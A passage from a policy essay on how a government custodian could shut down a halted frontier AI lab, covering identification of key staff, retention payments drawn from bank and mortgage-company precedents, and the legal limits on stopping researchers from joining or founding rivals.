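However, employees who ask the government to support tools for pacing AI development may not want it to seize their employer. A researcher can want every lab to slow down together and still oppose a halt at one of them, because the others would pull ahead. The signatories would probably be more willing to help with a halt that applied to all the labs.

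An earlier letter, from 2024, is weaker evidence because its signers asked for the freedom to speak, not for a slowdown. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk.

Some of the people most likely to help a custodian have already left. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company told her in late 2024 that it was dissolving her team. She could have looked for another job there, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, so she resigned. A custodian could usefully recruit former employees like her, at least while their knowledge was fresh. If a halt left other researchers without their usual work, many of them might resign too.

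Public letters are a poor guide to who would cooperate. If Toner is right, some of the people who signed the 2023 letter supporting Altman were afraid not to, and a halted lab could also have employees who are afraid to disagree publicly. Someone who wouldn't sign a public statement might still explain in private where the copies of the weights are. A custodian should therefore interview employees privately and one at a time in the first few days, before colleagues or a former leader can organise a common position.

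Closing a lab safely might take only a few dozen willing staff. But even if most staff cooperated, a few dozen who refused might be enough to start again elsewhere. At OpenAI, the head of research was among the first to resign.

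## Choosing key staff and paying them to stay

A custodian would have to identify the people who could close an AI lab safely and give them a reason to stay until the work was done. American bank regulators have rules for identifying key staff, and troubled companies have tried many ways of paying such people to stay, though there is little evidence that the payments work.

### Who counts as key

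Large US banks must file a list of key employees as part of a resolution plan, which gives the FDIC information it would need to sell or wind up the bank. Under its current rule, the FDIC (2024) counts someone as key if they have an essential role in a main line of business, a part of the bank that could be sold separately, or a service the bank needs to operate from day to day. It also counts anyone whose function, responsibility or knowledge may matter in dealing with the bank's failure. Key people may work for the bank's parent company or an outside supplier, and they should include anyone who holds a licence the bank needs.

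This definition does not depend on rank. In *IDI Resolution Plans* (2022), a set of answers to banks' questions, FDIC staff wrote that they did not need the name of every manager who looks after a building, but would expect banks to name the manager of a data centre. An employee whom the bank could easily replace might not need a detailed entry.

The bank must also recommend how to keep its key staff, with attention to those most likely to leave soon after a failure. This is sensible because some people are hard to replace but unlikely to leave, as a payments engineer two years from her pension might be. A custodian should spend most of its retention money on people who are both essential and likely to leave.

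In April 2025 the FDIC issued new guidance on the definition of key staff. According to American Banker's *FDIC narrows bank resolution plan requirements*, the guidance widened the term to include anyone critical to a bank's operations or strategy, but exempted employees who are easy to replace. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the 2024 rule was already broad and FDIC staff had suggested leaving out replaceable employees in 2022. Its main effect was probably to let banks shorten their lists of key staff with more confidence.

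A list of key staff in a filing may not be much use. Hill, who now chairs the FDIC, argued in 2023 that it was less useful than a bank's ability to produce an accurate, up-to-date list when it failed. Banks file full plans every two or three years. If one key employee in ten leaves each year, about 27% of the people on a three-year-old list will have left, and their replacements won't be on it. Someone can also become key without changing jobs, for example by being the last person who remembers how an old system works.

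But a custodian can't rely on this ability unless someone has tested it. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed a rule that would end its tests of banks' capabilities and remove more than half of what the plans must contain, as Freshfields' *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026) explains. Under a companion proposal, large banks could earn a small discount on their deposit insurance by passing a voluntary test, but that test would mainly check how well they can assemble data for buyers. The proposed rule would also free 16 of the 48 covered banks from filing, and the FDIC has already excused all 48 from filing in 2027. The lists the FDIC holds will therefore get older, and it may not check whether banks can produce new ones.

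The proposed rule would also require banks to identify any work permits they sponsor for key staff outside the United States, and any key employees who also work for an affiliate. The FDIC's reason for asking about shared employees, quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026), is that sharing can complicate efforts to retain them. If a bank fails and its parent goes bankrupt, a shared employee has two employers with opposing interests, and the FDIC can offer to continue only the bank's part of the job. The same difficulty would arise at Google DeepMind, which belongs to a much larger company. A custodian that seized only the AI research might find that the engineers who run the computers work for the parent.

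Work permits would matter even more at an AI lab, because many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens whose right to live there depends on their employer. On the most common skilled-worker visa, someone who loses their job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave. If a custodian dismissed these researchers, they might have to move abroad, where the halt order would not apply.

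No American law appears to require AI labs to keep a list of key staff. A halt law could follow Hill's argument and require each lab to be able to produce such a list within hours. This would also be safer than keeping a permanent list, which would be very useful to a spy or a rival's recruiter. The lab's managers would still choose the names, though, and managers who hoped to start again elsewhere might leave out the people they meant to take with them. The custodian could check their list against records that the lab keeps for other reasons. The on-call rota shows whom the lab calls when a system breaks, and the log of code changes shows whose approval other engineers need.

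### Forty-five days at one and a half times salary

The FDIC had no time to be selective at Silicon Valley Bank. It emailed staff an offer of 45 days of work at one and a half times their salary, as Nguyen and Schroeder reported in *Silicon Valley Bank staff offered 45 days of work*.

The extra pay was modest, at about 6% of annual salary, because it added half of ordinary pay for only 45 days, or about 12% of a year. For someone earning $120,000, it came to roughly $7,400 before tax. If all 8,528 employees had earned that much and stayed for the full period, the premium would have cost about $63 million, a small sum for a bank of that size.

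The offer was simple and covered everyone, so the FDIC did not need to work out which employees mattered. It also helped that the offer came from a government agency, because employees had little reason to trust promises from the bank. But the email told staff that the bank's former parent company would send details of their health insurance, and the parent filed for bankruptcy a week later. The FDIC's rule now requires large banks to describe in advance the benefits their key people receive.

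The main weakness was that the FDIC paid staff for their time, whether or not they finished the job. An employee who left on day 20 kept everything earned so far, so staff had less to lose by leaving as each day passed. The employee on $120,000 would have given up $7,400 by leaving on the first morning, but only about $800 with five days to go. The incentive to stay was therefore weakest at the end, when a handover to a buyer could be most delicate. A single payment of $7,400 on day 45 would have cost no more and kept the full incentive in place until then. However, it would have been harsher on people who had to leave early for good reasons, and it would have given nobody a reason to stay after day 45.

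The same flat rate also applied to a data-centre manager with three job offers and a clerk with none. Much of the money probably went to people who would have stayed for their ordinary pay, while the premium may have been too small to keep those with other options. Dozens of the bank's investment bankers soon moved to HSBC.

A custodian could use both approaches. A simple offer to everyone on the first night would give the custodian a few weeks to work out who should get a larger, individual award.

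### What an employer must show

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have to justify individual retention awards in some detail, and their conservator, FHFA, must approve each one. FHFA tightened its review in 2022 after a scandal over a $250,000 award to a Fannie Mae executive, which Phillips and Van Horn (2025) describe in *FHFA Followed Its Procedure for Reviewing Enterprise Employee Retention Award Proposals*. A whistleblower complained about the award, and investigators concluded that Fannie Mae had paid it on the orders of FHFA's director at the time and his chief of staff. Fannie Mae proposed it as a retention award, and FHFA's staff did not consider whether it was a kind of bonus that the law forbids.

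The Stock Act of 2012 is mainly about insider trading by members of Congress and other officials, but one section bans bonuses for senior executives of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac while the companies are in conservatorship. FHFA applies the ban to senior vice presidents and above, and to anyone who runs a main division, whatever their title.

Retention awards remain legal because FHFA defines a bonus as payment for past work, while a retention award encourages someone to stay. The distinction is reasonable but easy to abuse, since an employer can describe the same $250,000 either way. The best protection is to require evidence that the person might otherwise leave and that keeping them matters. Under FHFA's procedure, each proposal must now include seven items. The right-hand column below shows what a custodian might write about an imaginary engineer at a halted lab.

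| What FHFA requires | Example from a halted lab |
|---|---|
| Whether the person is an executive officer | No; she runs the storage systems and has no say over research |
| A business reason that explains the risk of departure | Two cloud companies have offered her jobs |
| How keeping the person would reduce the risk | Only she knows where all the old backups are |
| How the employer chose the period | Ten weeks to find every copy of the weights and two to check the result |
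| How it worked out the payment schedule | Two-thirds when an outside engineer confirms the result, the rest six months later |
| How it worked out the amount | The likely cost to her of turning down the other jobs |
| Confirmation that no other retention award covers the person | The lab's earlier award to her has expired |

FHFA's reviewers can then consider the rationale, the amount, the amount as a percentage of the person's total direct pay, the length of the period, and the payment schedule. The percentage is a useful check because $250,000 would be a very large sum for a payroll clerk but might not persuade a leading AI researcher to stay any longer.

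Congress has been stricter about companies in ordinary bankruptcy. In 2005, after complaints that executives of bankrupt companies were collecting large sums for staying, it added section 503(c) to the Bankruptcy Code. The section limits when a company can pay insiders to stay. Insiders are mainly directors, officers and others in control of the company. The company must prove that the payment is essential to keep the person because they have a genuine job offer at the same or higher pay, and that their services are essential to the survival of the business.

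An insider's retention payment is also limited to ten times the average similar payment that the company made to non-management employees in the same calendar year. If ordinary staff got $8,000 on average to stay, an executive could get no more than $80,000. If ordinary staff got no such payments, the limit is 25% of any similar payment the executive received the year before. Severance pay for insiders has its own limits.

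Few executives can meet these conditions, so companies often offer them incentive plans instead, which pay them for reaching targets. Courts judge real incentive plans by a looser test, which they also apply to retention awards for ordinary staff. If an executive is almost certain to reach the target, the plan is hard to distinguish from a payment for staying, and judges have rejected some plans for this reason.

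A new halt law would not have to follow section 503(c), and two of that section's conditions would work badly at a lab. Requiring a genuine job offer from elsewhere gives every key executive a reason to look for one, and some will accept it. Nobody could meet the requirement of being essential to the survival of the business if the custodian had orders to close it. But the limit based on ordinary employees' awards is worth copying, because managers who want larger awards for themselves must first give larger ones to ordinary employees.

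Companies also got around the section by paying executives just before filing, since it covers only payments made during a bankruptcy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that 42 companies had awarded executives about $165 million in retention bonuses between five months and two days before they filed. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 7,300 companies that filed for this kind of bankruptcy in fiscal year 2020 asked a court to approve bonuses during the case, and courts approved nearly all of those requests. An AI lab's board that saw a halt coming could also pay its leaders early, so a halt law should let the custodian cancel or recover awards from the last few months before the takeover.

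### Who stayed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have an unusually long record of trying to keep staff while under state control, and the early years looked worrying. In November 2011 Fannie Mae's chief executive told Congress that employees were already leaving voluntarily at twice the company's usual rate. Freddie Mac's chief executive said that departures among its best performers had risen markedly. But the hearing was about whether the companies' executives should receive millions in bonuses, so both men had a reason to stress the risk of losing staff.

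FHFA's inspector general looked into the problem in the units that managed the companies' investments. These units handled more than $1.1 trillion in mortgage-related assets, and some parts of them had lost tens of billions of dollars since the takeover. *FHFA's Oversight of Capital Markets Human Capital* (Grob, 2013) covers January 2010 to September 2012. The rate of voluntary departures in Fannie Mae's unit rose somewhat, but the unit grew from 108 people to 143. In Freddie Mac's unit, the rate rose noticeably in 2011, then fell in 2012. Grob concluded that the risk was still a concern but that the companies had managed it well enough to make further study unnecessary.

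The report is good evidence against the fear that state control would cause a mass departure of staff. It is less informative about key staff, since a headcount gives a trader with 15 years' experience the same weight as a newly hired replacement. The turnover rate also divides each year's departures by the number of staff at the end of the previous year, so in a growing unit it overstates how likely any one person was to leave. The inspector general did not test the companies' data. US unemployment was above 8% for nearly the whole period, which may have kept more people in their jobs than anything the conservator did.

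There is less evidence on individual awards. Fannie Mae proposed 46 to FHFA in 2020 and 2021. In the two years from October 2022, it and Freddie Mac together proposed only three, according to Phillips and Van Horn, who did not investigate why. The new paperwork may have deterred weak proposals or good ones, or fewer people may have been threatening to leave.

All three proposals were for senior executives. FHFA approved Fannie Mae's, but the executive left before receiving any of the money. FHFA asked Freddie Mac to withdraw the other two, one of which lacked six of the seven required items. In the other, Freddie Mac argued that an executive might leave because it had passed him over for promotion. Almost three months after someone else got the job, he was still there and hadn't said he planned to leave.

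The failed award at least cost Fannie Mae nothing, because it had promised to pay only if the executive stayed. If it had paid in advance, it would have had to try to recover the money. Freddie Mac's rejected proposal is harder to judge, because people who are looking for another job rarely tell their employer, so three quiet months don't prove much.

Limits on chief executives' pay caused a different problem. Congress has capped the pay of each company's chief executive at $600,000, but in 2018 the highest-paid executive under Freddie Mac's chief received $3.25 million. When Freddie Mac's chief executive planned to retire, the board thought the cap would make it hard to recruit from outside and worried that an internal candidate might leave. It proposed appointing a deputy who would learn the job and gradually take it over. FHFA approved the plan, with the title changed to president, and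 agreed to pay the new president $3.25 million a year.

Freddie Mac was then paying $3.85 million for duties that had previously cost it $600,000. *FHFA's Approval of Senior Executive Succession Planning at Freddie Mac* (2019), an evaluation by FHFA's inspector general, found that the arrangement had circumvented the cap. The inspector general recommended that FHFA reassess the president's pay, but FHFA declined. The president became chief executive that July at $600,000 a year and left about 18 months later. A halt law that capped pay for a single post could be circumvented in the same way, so it would be better to cap the senior team's total pay.

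Corporate bankruptcy gives researchers many more cases. *Provision of Management Incentives in Bankrupt Firms* (2017), by the finance professors Vidhan Goyal and Wei Wang, examines bonus plans at large bankrupt American companies. It finds that companies tended to adopt these plans when they had a real problem keeping staff and when creditors had a lot of influence. Critics suspect that managers use the plans to enrich themselves, but creditors lose money if a plan is wasteful, so their approval is mildly reassuring.

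It doesn't show that the payments kept anyone who would otherwise have left. Companies choose whether to adopt a plan, and those that do may also have better lawyers or a business more worth saving. Comparing employees within one company has a similar problem, because managers usually offer awards to the people they expect to lose. If 20% of those with awards leave, compared with 10% of everyone else, the awards may still have worked, because 40% of the recipients might have left without them. Managers might also give awards to favourites who never meant to leave, which would make the plan look effective even if it kept no one.

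Measuring the effect of a retention award requires a group of similar employees who did not get it. Silicon Valley Bank has no such group because the FDIC made everyone the same offer, and a single approved award at Fannie Mae can't provide one either. The FDIC could learn more by varying its offer between failed banks, for example by paying the same premium weekly at some and at the end at others. This would be slow because only a few banks fail in most years, but it would cost almost nothing.

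### Why these tools weaken in a halt

AI labs rely heavily on shares to keep their staff. An employee typically receives them in instalments over several years and forfeits the rest by leaving. For an engineer due $2 million in shares over the next two years, leaving would cost $1 million a year. If a halt cut the value of the shares by 90% in a day, leaving would cost her only $100,000 a year, and the lab would lose its strongest means of keeping her.

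Some of the value might survive, because the lab could keep earning money from its existing models and the government might have to compensate its owners. But outside investors usually hold shares that are paid out before employees' shares, so staff could receive very little even if the company were still worth a great deal.

Shares may then make it harder for the custodian to keep staff. If former colleagues started a company in a country without a halt, they could offer the engineer a stake in it. The stake would be worth little at first but might be worth a fortune later, especially with one of the leading competitors closed. The custodian could not offer her a comparable chance of becoming rich.

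A closing date, say six months away, gives staff another reason to start looking for a new job now, and the most capable people usually find one first. Their departure leaves more work for everyone else and makes staying less attractive. A custodian that kept the date secret would avoid some of this, but the staff would guess, and it would lose their trust when they found out.

A rough calculation shows how large an award may have to be. Suppose an engineer has a job offer that pays $200,000 a year more than any other job she expects to find, and she would stay for two years, so losing the offer would cost her $400,000. If she thinks the offer has a 30% chance of being gone by the closing date, waiting costs her $120,000 on average. A smaller award would probably not keep her unless she had other reasons to stay. A premium of $7,400, like the one at Silicon Valley Bank, would be enough only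 if she thought the risk was below 2%.

Cash is the obvious replacement for shares. The custodian should put the money into a separate account that the lab's creditors can't reach and a later government can't easily take back. Otherwise, employees who had just lost most of their savings would have good reason to doubt another promise of payment.

**Payment on completion** would keep the incentive strong until the end, but the custodian would have to define completion carefully. If it paid by the week, staff would have a reason to make the work last, as the bank receivers of the 1920s allegedly did to increase their commissions. If it paid as soon as staff said they had finished, they might say so with one copy of the weights still missing. The custodian could avoid both problems by fixing the amount in advance, having an outside engineer check the work, and holding back a third of the money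 for six months in case another copy turned up. It should also pay in full if it ended someone's job early through no fault of theirs, because employees would otherwise fear dismissal just before the payment date.

**Guaranteed later work** might let the custodian pay a much smaller award. If the custodian could promise the engineer a similar two-year job from the closing date, she would lose little by turning down the offer. The government bodies that test AI models need people like her, and public money could pay for university posts. The promise should name the employer, the salary and the starting date. It would probably work best for systems engineers and security specialists, who would do much of the work of a safe closure. Many frontier researchers want above all to build more capable models, and the custodian could not offer them that work.

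These payments would not automatically cover key people who work for other companies. In its 2022 answers, the FDIC told banks that their retention arrangements only had to include employees, even though a contractor can count as key. At a lab, some of the people who know the computers best may work for a cloud company. The custodian could pay that company to keep named technicians on the job and hold back part of the fee until the end.

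Many people would object to paying the staff of a lab that the government had stopped because its work was dangerous, and public anger can wreck a retention plan. In March 2009 AIG, an insurance company that the US government had rescued and mostly owned, made retention payments to employees of the unit whose financial bets had nearly ruined it. Many of these employees were winding down the unit's contracts, much as a lab's staff would wind down its work during a halt. According to New York's attorney general, 73 people received at least $1 million each, and 11 of them had already left the company. Within days the House of Representatives voted for a 90% tax on such bonuses. The Senate never passed it, but many employees agreed to return money.

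AIG had promised the payments before the rescue, so the government inherited terms that it might never have accepted. A custodian could limit such problems by reviewing existing awards in the first week and paying new ones only to people who finish the work. It could also publish the rules and the total cost before the press reports them.

The best answer to the objection is that the government would be buying a service it needs. An engineer who loses $1.8 million in shares and then receives $120,000 for three months of careful work has not profited from the halt, so the prospect of such an award would hardly encourage anyone to build dangerous models. Many of the people needed for a safe closure also never decided what the lab should build. The custodian should normally exclude the leaders who did from retention awards, and pay them a fee for a fixed piece of work if it needs their advice.

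Retention payments would still be unfair to some people. A researcher who resigned in protest a month before the halt would get nothing, while a colleague who kept working on the model would be paid to help shut it down. If the researcher who resigned still knew the systems, the custodian could hire her back on the same terms.

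## Legal limits on stopping researchers from joining or founding a rival

If a researcher turns down a retention award and leaves a halted lab, the custodian needs a legal way to stop her from continuing the work elsewhere. American law offers several, but most exist to protect an employer's business or the nation's secrets and do little to control how a person uses her skills.

| Tool | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
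|---|---|---|
| Non-compete clause | Joining or founding a rival for a limited time, in places that enforce such clauses | Almost any move to a rival in California |
| Garden leave | Starting a new job for some months, at the employer's expense | Starting it afterwards |
| Trade-secret suit | Taking or using secret files, code and methods | Taking a job, or using general skill |
| Secrecy law | Passing on the information it covers | The work itself, unless the law also bans that |
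| Export controls | Sharing controlled know-how with foreigners | Sharing it with other Americans at home |
| Ban on the work | The work, whoever the employer is | The same work in a country that ignores the ban |

### Non-compete clauses and garden leave

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining or founding a rival for some time after leaving. Such clauses are nearly useless in California, where several frontier labs are based. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024) voids any contract that restrains someone from "a lawful profession, trade, or business". Since January 2024, the section has expressly covered every non-compete in an employment contract, however narrow, with a few exceptions.

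A companion section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, makes these clauses unenforceable wherever the parties signed them. An employer who tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and an employee who sues and wins can recover her lawyers' fees. A custodian who inherited a lab's old contracts and sent warning letters to departed researchers might therefore have to pay their legal bills. It is unclear how far the section applies outside California. A year after it took effect, the law firm Fisher Phillips noted that no California appellate court had interpreted it.

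One exception lets an owner who sells all their shares in a business promise the buyer not to compete with it, so a government that bought out a lab's founders might ask them for that promise. But the promise binds them only while the buyer carries on a similar business, and a custodian that had closed the lab's research would have trouble meeting that condition.

Most other states enforce reasonable non-competes to some degree. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to ban nearly all of them nationally in 2024, but a Texas court blocked the rule two weeks before it was due to take effect. The FTC dropped its appeals in September 2025 and removed the rule in February 2026, according to the Federal Register. So a custodian might still enforce a non-compete against a researcher in New York, though the researcher could improve her chances of escaping it by moving to San Francisco.

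Garden leave is a gentler version of the same restraint, in which the departing employee is still employed and paid but may not work, for a rival or at all. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using paid non-competes for some staff in Britain. Six months was common for people working on Google's Gemini models, and some senior researchers had to wait a year. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that every week someone at DeepMind asked him in despair how to escape.

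This suggests that garden leave does delay people, and a year's delay matters more in AI than in most industries. But keeping 300 researchers at home on $1 million a year each would cost $300 million a year, and the halt might have to last much longer than one year. Using these contracts for a halt also raises a legal difficulty, because English courts enforce a restraint after employment only if it goes no further than needed to protect a legitimate business interest. A departing researcher could argue that a lab which has shut its research for good has no such interest left in that work.

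### Trade-secret suits

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court when someone takes or uses valuable information that the company has tried to keep secret. Model weights, training code and the results of failed experiments could qualify. In extraordinary cases, a judge can order stolen material seized without warning the person who has it. A custodian that had taken over the lab's rights could presumably sue and request such seizures from the first day.

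In the worst cases, employees who take trade secrets can be prosecuted. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while dealing with technology companies in China. If a custodian finds someone copying the lab's model weights, it should contact the police before its civil lawyers.

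The Act is much weaker against someone who takes only what she remembers. A court can't use it to stop a person from taking a job. It can put conditions on the job, but they must be based on evidence that she is likely to misuse secrets, "and not merely on the information the person knows". The order also can't conflict with a state law, such as California's, that protects the freedom to practise a lawful profession. A judge can forbid a researcher to use her old lab's data recipe at her new employer, but probably can't stop her from working there because she remembers it.

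A court is much more likely to restrict a researcher's move to a rival if there is evidence that the researcher copied files. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued an engineer, accusing him of taking confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. A judge reportedly barred him temporarily from working on generative AI there. Whether a custodian gets a useful court order could depend on its logs of who downloaded what, so it should preserve them before anyone resigns.

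xAI did much worse when it sued OpenAI itself. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed to eight former employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI revised its complaint and lost again in June. Lin held that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. She thought another attempt would be "futile" and dismissed the case for good, The Next Web (2026) added.

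Sarah Tishler, a litigator quoted by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explained that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets. Suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and even downloaded files were not enough on their own. This would be hard for a custodian to prove, because the evidence of use is inside the rival's systems, and a court won't let the custodian look there until its lawsuit gets past the first stage.

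An August 2025 ruling makes the first stage of a lawsuit a little easier. The federal appeals court that covers California held that the Act does not require a company to identify its secrets in detail at the start, according to White & Case's *Ninth Circuit relaxes standard for pleading federal trade secrets claims in California*. A custodian could therefore sue a week after taking over, before it had a full list of what was missing.

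But a custodian that wins in court may only get damages, which might not stop the rival. Courts usually measure damages by what the owner lost or what the taker gained. A closed lab may have lost very little, and a well-funded rival might be willing to pay for what it gained and keep going.

### First Citizens v. HSBC

The best-documented attempt to use these laws after a takeover involves Silicon Valley Bank. On 13 March 2023, three days after the bank failed, the British bank HSBC bought its UK arm. David Sabow, who had run the failed bank's technology and healthcare banking in North America, joined HSBC within days. On 27 March, First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, bought most of what remained. On Easter Sunday, 9 April, 42 employees resigned within half an hour of one another and went to HSBC.

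First Citizens sued the next month for over $1 billion, Bloomberg Law's *First Citizens Sues HSBC for Stealing SVB Staff, Secrets* (2023) reported. It alleged that Sabow had designed a scheme called Project Colony, which began with six leaders who could persuade 35 more bankers to follow. It also alleged that he used the failed bank's data to estimate that the new team could earn HSBC $66 million in its first year and nearly $1.3 billion by the fifth, Banking Dive reported. The 42 were about half a percent of the bank's 8,500 employees. First Citizens had picked the same six leaders to help it take over the business, so both banks seem to have identified the same people as key staff.

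HSBC denied wrongdoing and said that Sabow's recruiting had begun before First Citizens' purchase. It also argued that the bankers had no firm job to leave. Bloomberg's *HSBC Gains Edge Against $1 Billion SVB Banker-Poaching Suit* (2024) reports HSBC's claims that First Citizens had agreed to pay them only until it decided whether to hire them, and that the one-page form they had signed was not a job offer. A custodian that leaves staff unsure whether they will keep their jobs will find it hard to object when another employer offers them firm ones.

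In her first ruling, in January 2024, Judge Laurel Beeler found viable theories against Sabow and HSBC's UK business but criticized First Citizens for lumping the other defendants together. Some of its claims also seemed to concern events before it bought the bank, Banking Dive reported. First Citizens rewrote its complaint, and in July she dismissed most of the new version too.

Reuters' *Judge trims First Citizens claims that HSBC poached Silicon Valley Bank workers* (2024) reports two grounds for the judge's July ruling. She found that she had no power to hear some of the claims because they concerned conduct outside California, which left open whether that conduct was legal. She also found that First Citizens had not shown an illegal conspiracy by several HSBC companies and former employees. The allegations against most defendants, she wrote, showed only "a failed bank and employees decamping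 to a better business opportunity".

A contract claim against Sabow survived, as did trade-secret claims against him, HSBC's US bank and the former UK arm, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge largely dismisses First Citizen's $1B lawsuit against HSBC* (2024). HSBC had not asked the judge to dismiss the trade-secret claims at that stage, so their survival is weaker support for First Citizens than it looks.

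In May 2026 the court again dismissed most of First Citizens' suit against HSBC. It still had no jurisdiction over some defendants, and the latest complaint had not fixed the earlier faults, according to *HSBC Defeats Most Claims In First Citizens' Poaching Suit* (Weld, 2026). The court also dismissed legal claims that First Citizens said it had acquired from the FDIC, according to HSBC's interim report of August 2026. The remaining claims were proceeding against two HSBC companies and one individual.

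The surviving claims could still succeed, so the rulings do not establish that a rival may freely raid a seized company. But those claims were still unresolved more than three years after the resignations, and the bankers had long since moved. First Citizens was seeking money, which can compensate a bank for lost profits. A custodian of an AI lab would want to stop the researchers' work for a rival, and three years is far too long to wait.

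A custodian should worry most about jurisdiction. Part of the case failed because too little of the alleged conduct was connected to California, although Beeler's July 2024 ruling let First Citizens try to establish jurisdiction over HSBC's UK arm. A new AI company in Singapore or Abu Dhabi could be even harder to sue. If a rival recruits during the receivership, the custodian should probably bring the claim itself rather than assume that a later buyer can.

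### Secrecy law and export controls

Unlike trade-secret law, secrecy law lets the government act without proving that a business has suffered. The strongest American example is the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. It covers a category called Restricted Data, which includes information on designing nuclear weapons and producing the material for them. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even someone working at home who has never had a government job. Passing it on to help a foreign country can lead to life imprisonment.

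A similar law for AI could forbid a researcher from disclosing how her lab trained its latest model. She could still change jobs, but she would be much less useful to a new employer if she could not explain what she knew. But nuclear weapons information began inside a secret government programme, whereas AI researchers have published much of their field, and thousands of people at competing labs know similar methods. A secrecy law passed now could protect at most the newest methods, and only until someone else worked them out and published them abroad.

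The nuclear system also controlled production as well as information. The original Act gave the government a near monopoly on producing bomb material, and a later provision forbids taking part in producing it abroad without permission from the Secretary of Energy. In 2017 a court sentenced Szuhsiung Ho, an American engineer, to two years in prison under this provision for recruiting American experts to help a Chinese state nuclear company. The provision is closer to what a custodian needs than secrecy rules are, because it covers a person's help as well as documents.

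Export controls are easier to use because they already cover many technologies. Under the Commerce Department's rules, releasing controlled technology in the United States to a foreign citizen who is not a permanent resident is a "deemed export". Explaining a controlled process to a Chinese citizen in California can therefore require the same licence as sending it to China. The rules generally exempt published information, and they would not stop an American from explaining the process to another American and starting a company in the United States.

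The department can also control what Americans do abroad. In October 2022 it required US citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China, even if no American product was involved. Chinese chip companies lost American staff within weeks. That is encouraging for a custodian, but those staff had a simple choice between their job and their legal standing at home, and the rule covered only China, while a halted lab's researchers could go to dozens of countries.

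In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Even if it had survived, it would not have restricted researchers who knew how to train another such model.

### Making people stay

In the United States, the Thirteenth Amendment prevents a custodian from legally forcing key staff to stay in their jobs. It bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, and the Supreme Court has long applied it to people who agreed to work and then changed their minds. Alonzo Bailey, a farm worker in Alabama, took a $15 advance on a year's contract and left after little more than a month. State law treated this as evidence of fraud, and a court convicted him. In 1911 the Supreme Court struck down the law because a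 state may not use the threat of prosecution to make someone work off a debt.

An employer could still sue for the money, but California now restricts that too. It bans most "stay-or-pay" terms, which make workers owe their employer money if they leave, in contracts signed since January 2026 (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*). The ban is another reason to pay retention awards at the end of the work.

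Courts also have limited power to order people not to quit. A provision of the U.S. Code dating from 1914 bars federal courts from forbidding anyone to leave a job, "whether singly or in concert", in a dispute over terms of employment. A state custodian might be exempt, though. When the government seized the coal mines in 1946 and the miners struck, a judge ordered their union to call off the strike. The Supreme Court upheld the order, holding that Congress had not meant the limit to apply to the government as an employer. So a custodian might be able to stop an organised walkout, but no case suggests it could stop an individual engineer from resigning.

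Britain went much further during the Second World War. From March 1941, Essential Work Orders prevented millions of people in important industries from leaving their jobs without an official's permission. In return, their employers could not dismiss them freely and had to guarantee a minimum wage. Most people accepted this because the country was in danger of invasion and the rules applied to nearly everybody, but neither reason would apply to researchers at a single halted lab.

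The American wartime system limited whom employers could hire. In many areas, an employer could not hire a worker who had left an essential job unless the worker had a "statement of availability". Workers could still quit, but they might then have to wait for a new job. In 1944 President Roosevelt asked Congress for a law to direct civilians into war work, but Congress never passed one.

The government could forbid the remaining labs to put a halted lab's former staff on frontier work, since five frontier labs are much easier to supervise than thousands of researchers. It should not try to arrange this informally. In 2010 the Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other companies abandon agreements not to recruit one another's employees, because it considered the agreements illegal under competition law. Labs that made such a promise to please a custodian could face the same accusation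 unless a statute protected them.

China appears to be using travel limits on AI researchers and founders. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The next month, The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, had handed over their passports and could not travel abroad freely. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta had agreed to buy, from leaving the country during a review of the deal. The Chinese government has not published a general rule on such limits.

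Such limits probably keep some people in the country, but they also give talented researchers abroad a good reason not to return. An American version would be harder to defend. The Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former intelligence officer who was exposing American agents abroad, but Agee had announced what he was doing, while a researcher who books a flight to London has made no such announcement. Many of the lab's staff would also be foreign citizens. Refusing to let them go home would cause disputes with their governments, and the United States would need some of those governments to make the halt work.

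### Forbidding one kind of work

The law treats forcing someone to work very differently from forbidding one kind of work. An English case from 1852 is still the standard illustration. Johanna Wagner, an opera singer, had agreed to sing only at Benjamin Lumley's theatre in London, then accepted a better offer from a rival. The judge said he could not make her sing for Lumley, but he ordered her not to sing for anyone else during the contract, which she could obey by not singing at all.

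The distinction weakens if the prohibition leaves a person no other way to earn a living, because it then pushes them back to their old job. In 1936 an English court ordered the film star Bette Davis not to act for other studios, partly because she could support herself by doing something else. AI researchers can do this more easily than most people. A researcher barred from training frontier models could still work on medical imaging, teach, test models for the government, or earn a great deal at an investment fund. A law that barred them from all machine learning work would leave them much less choice.

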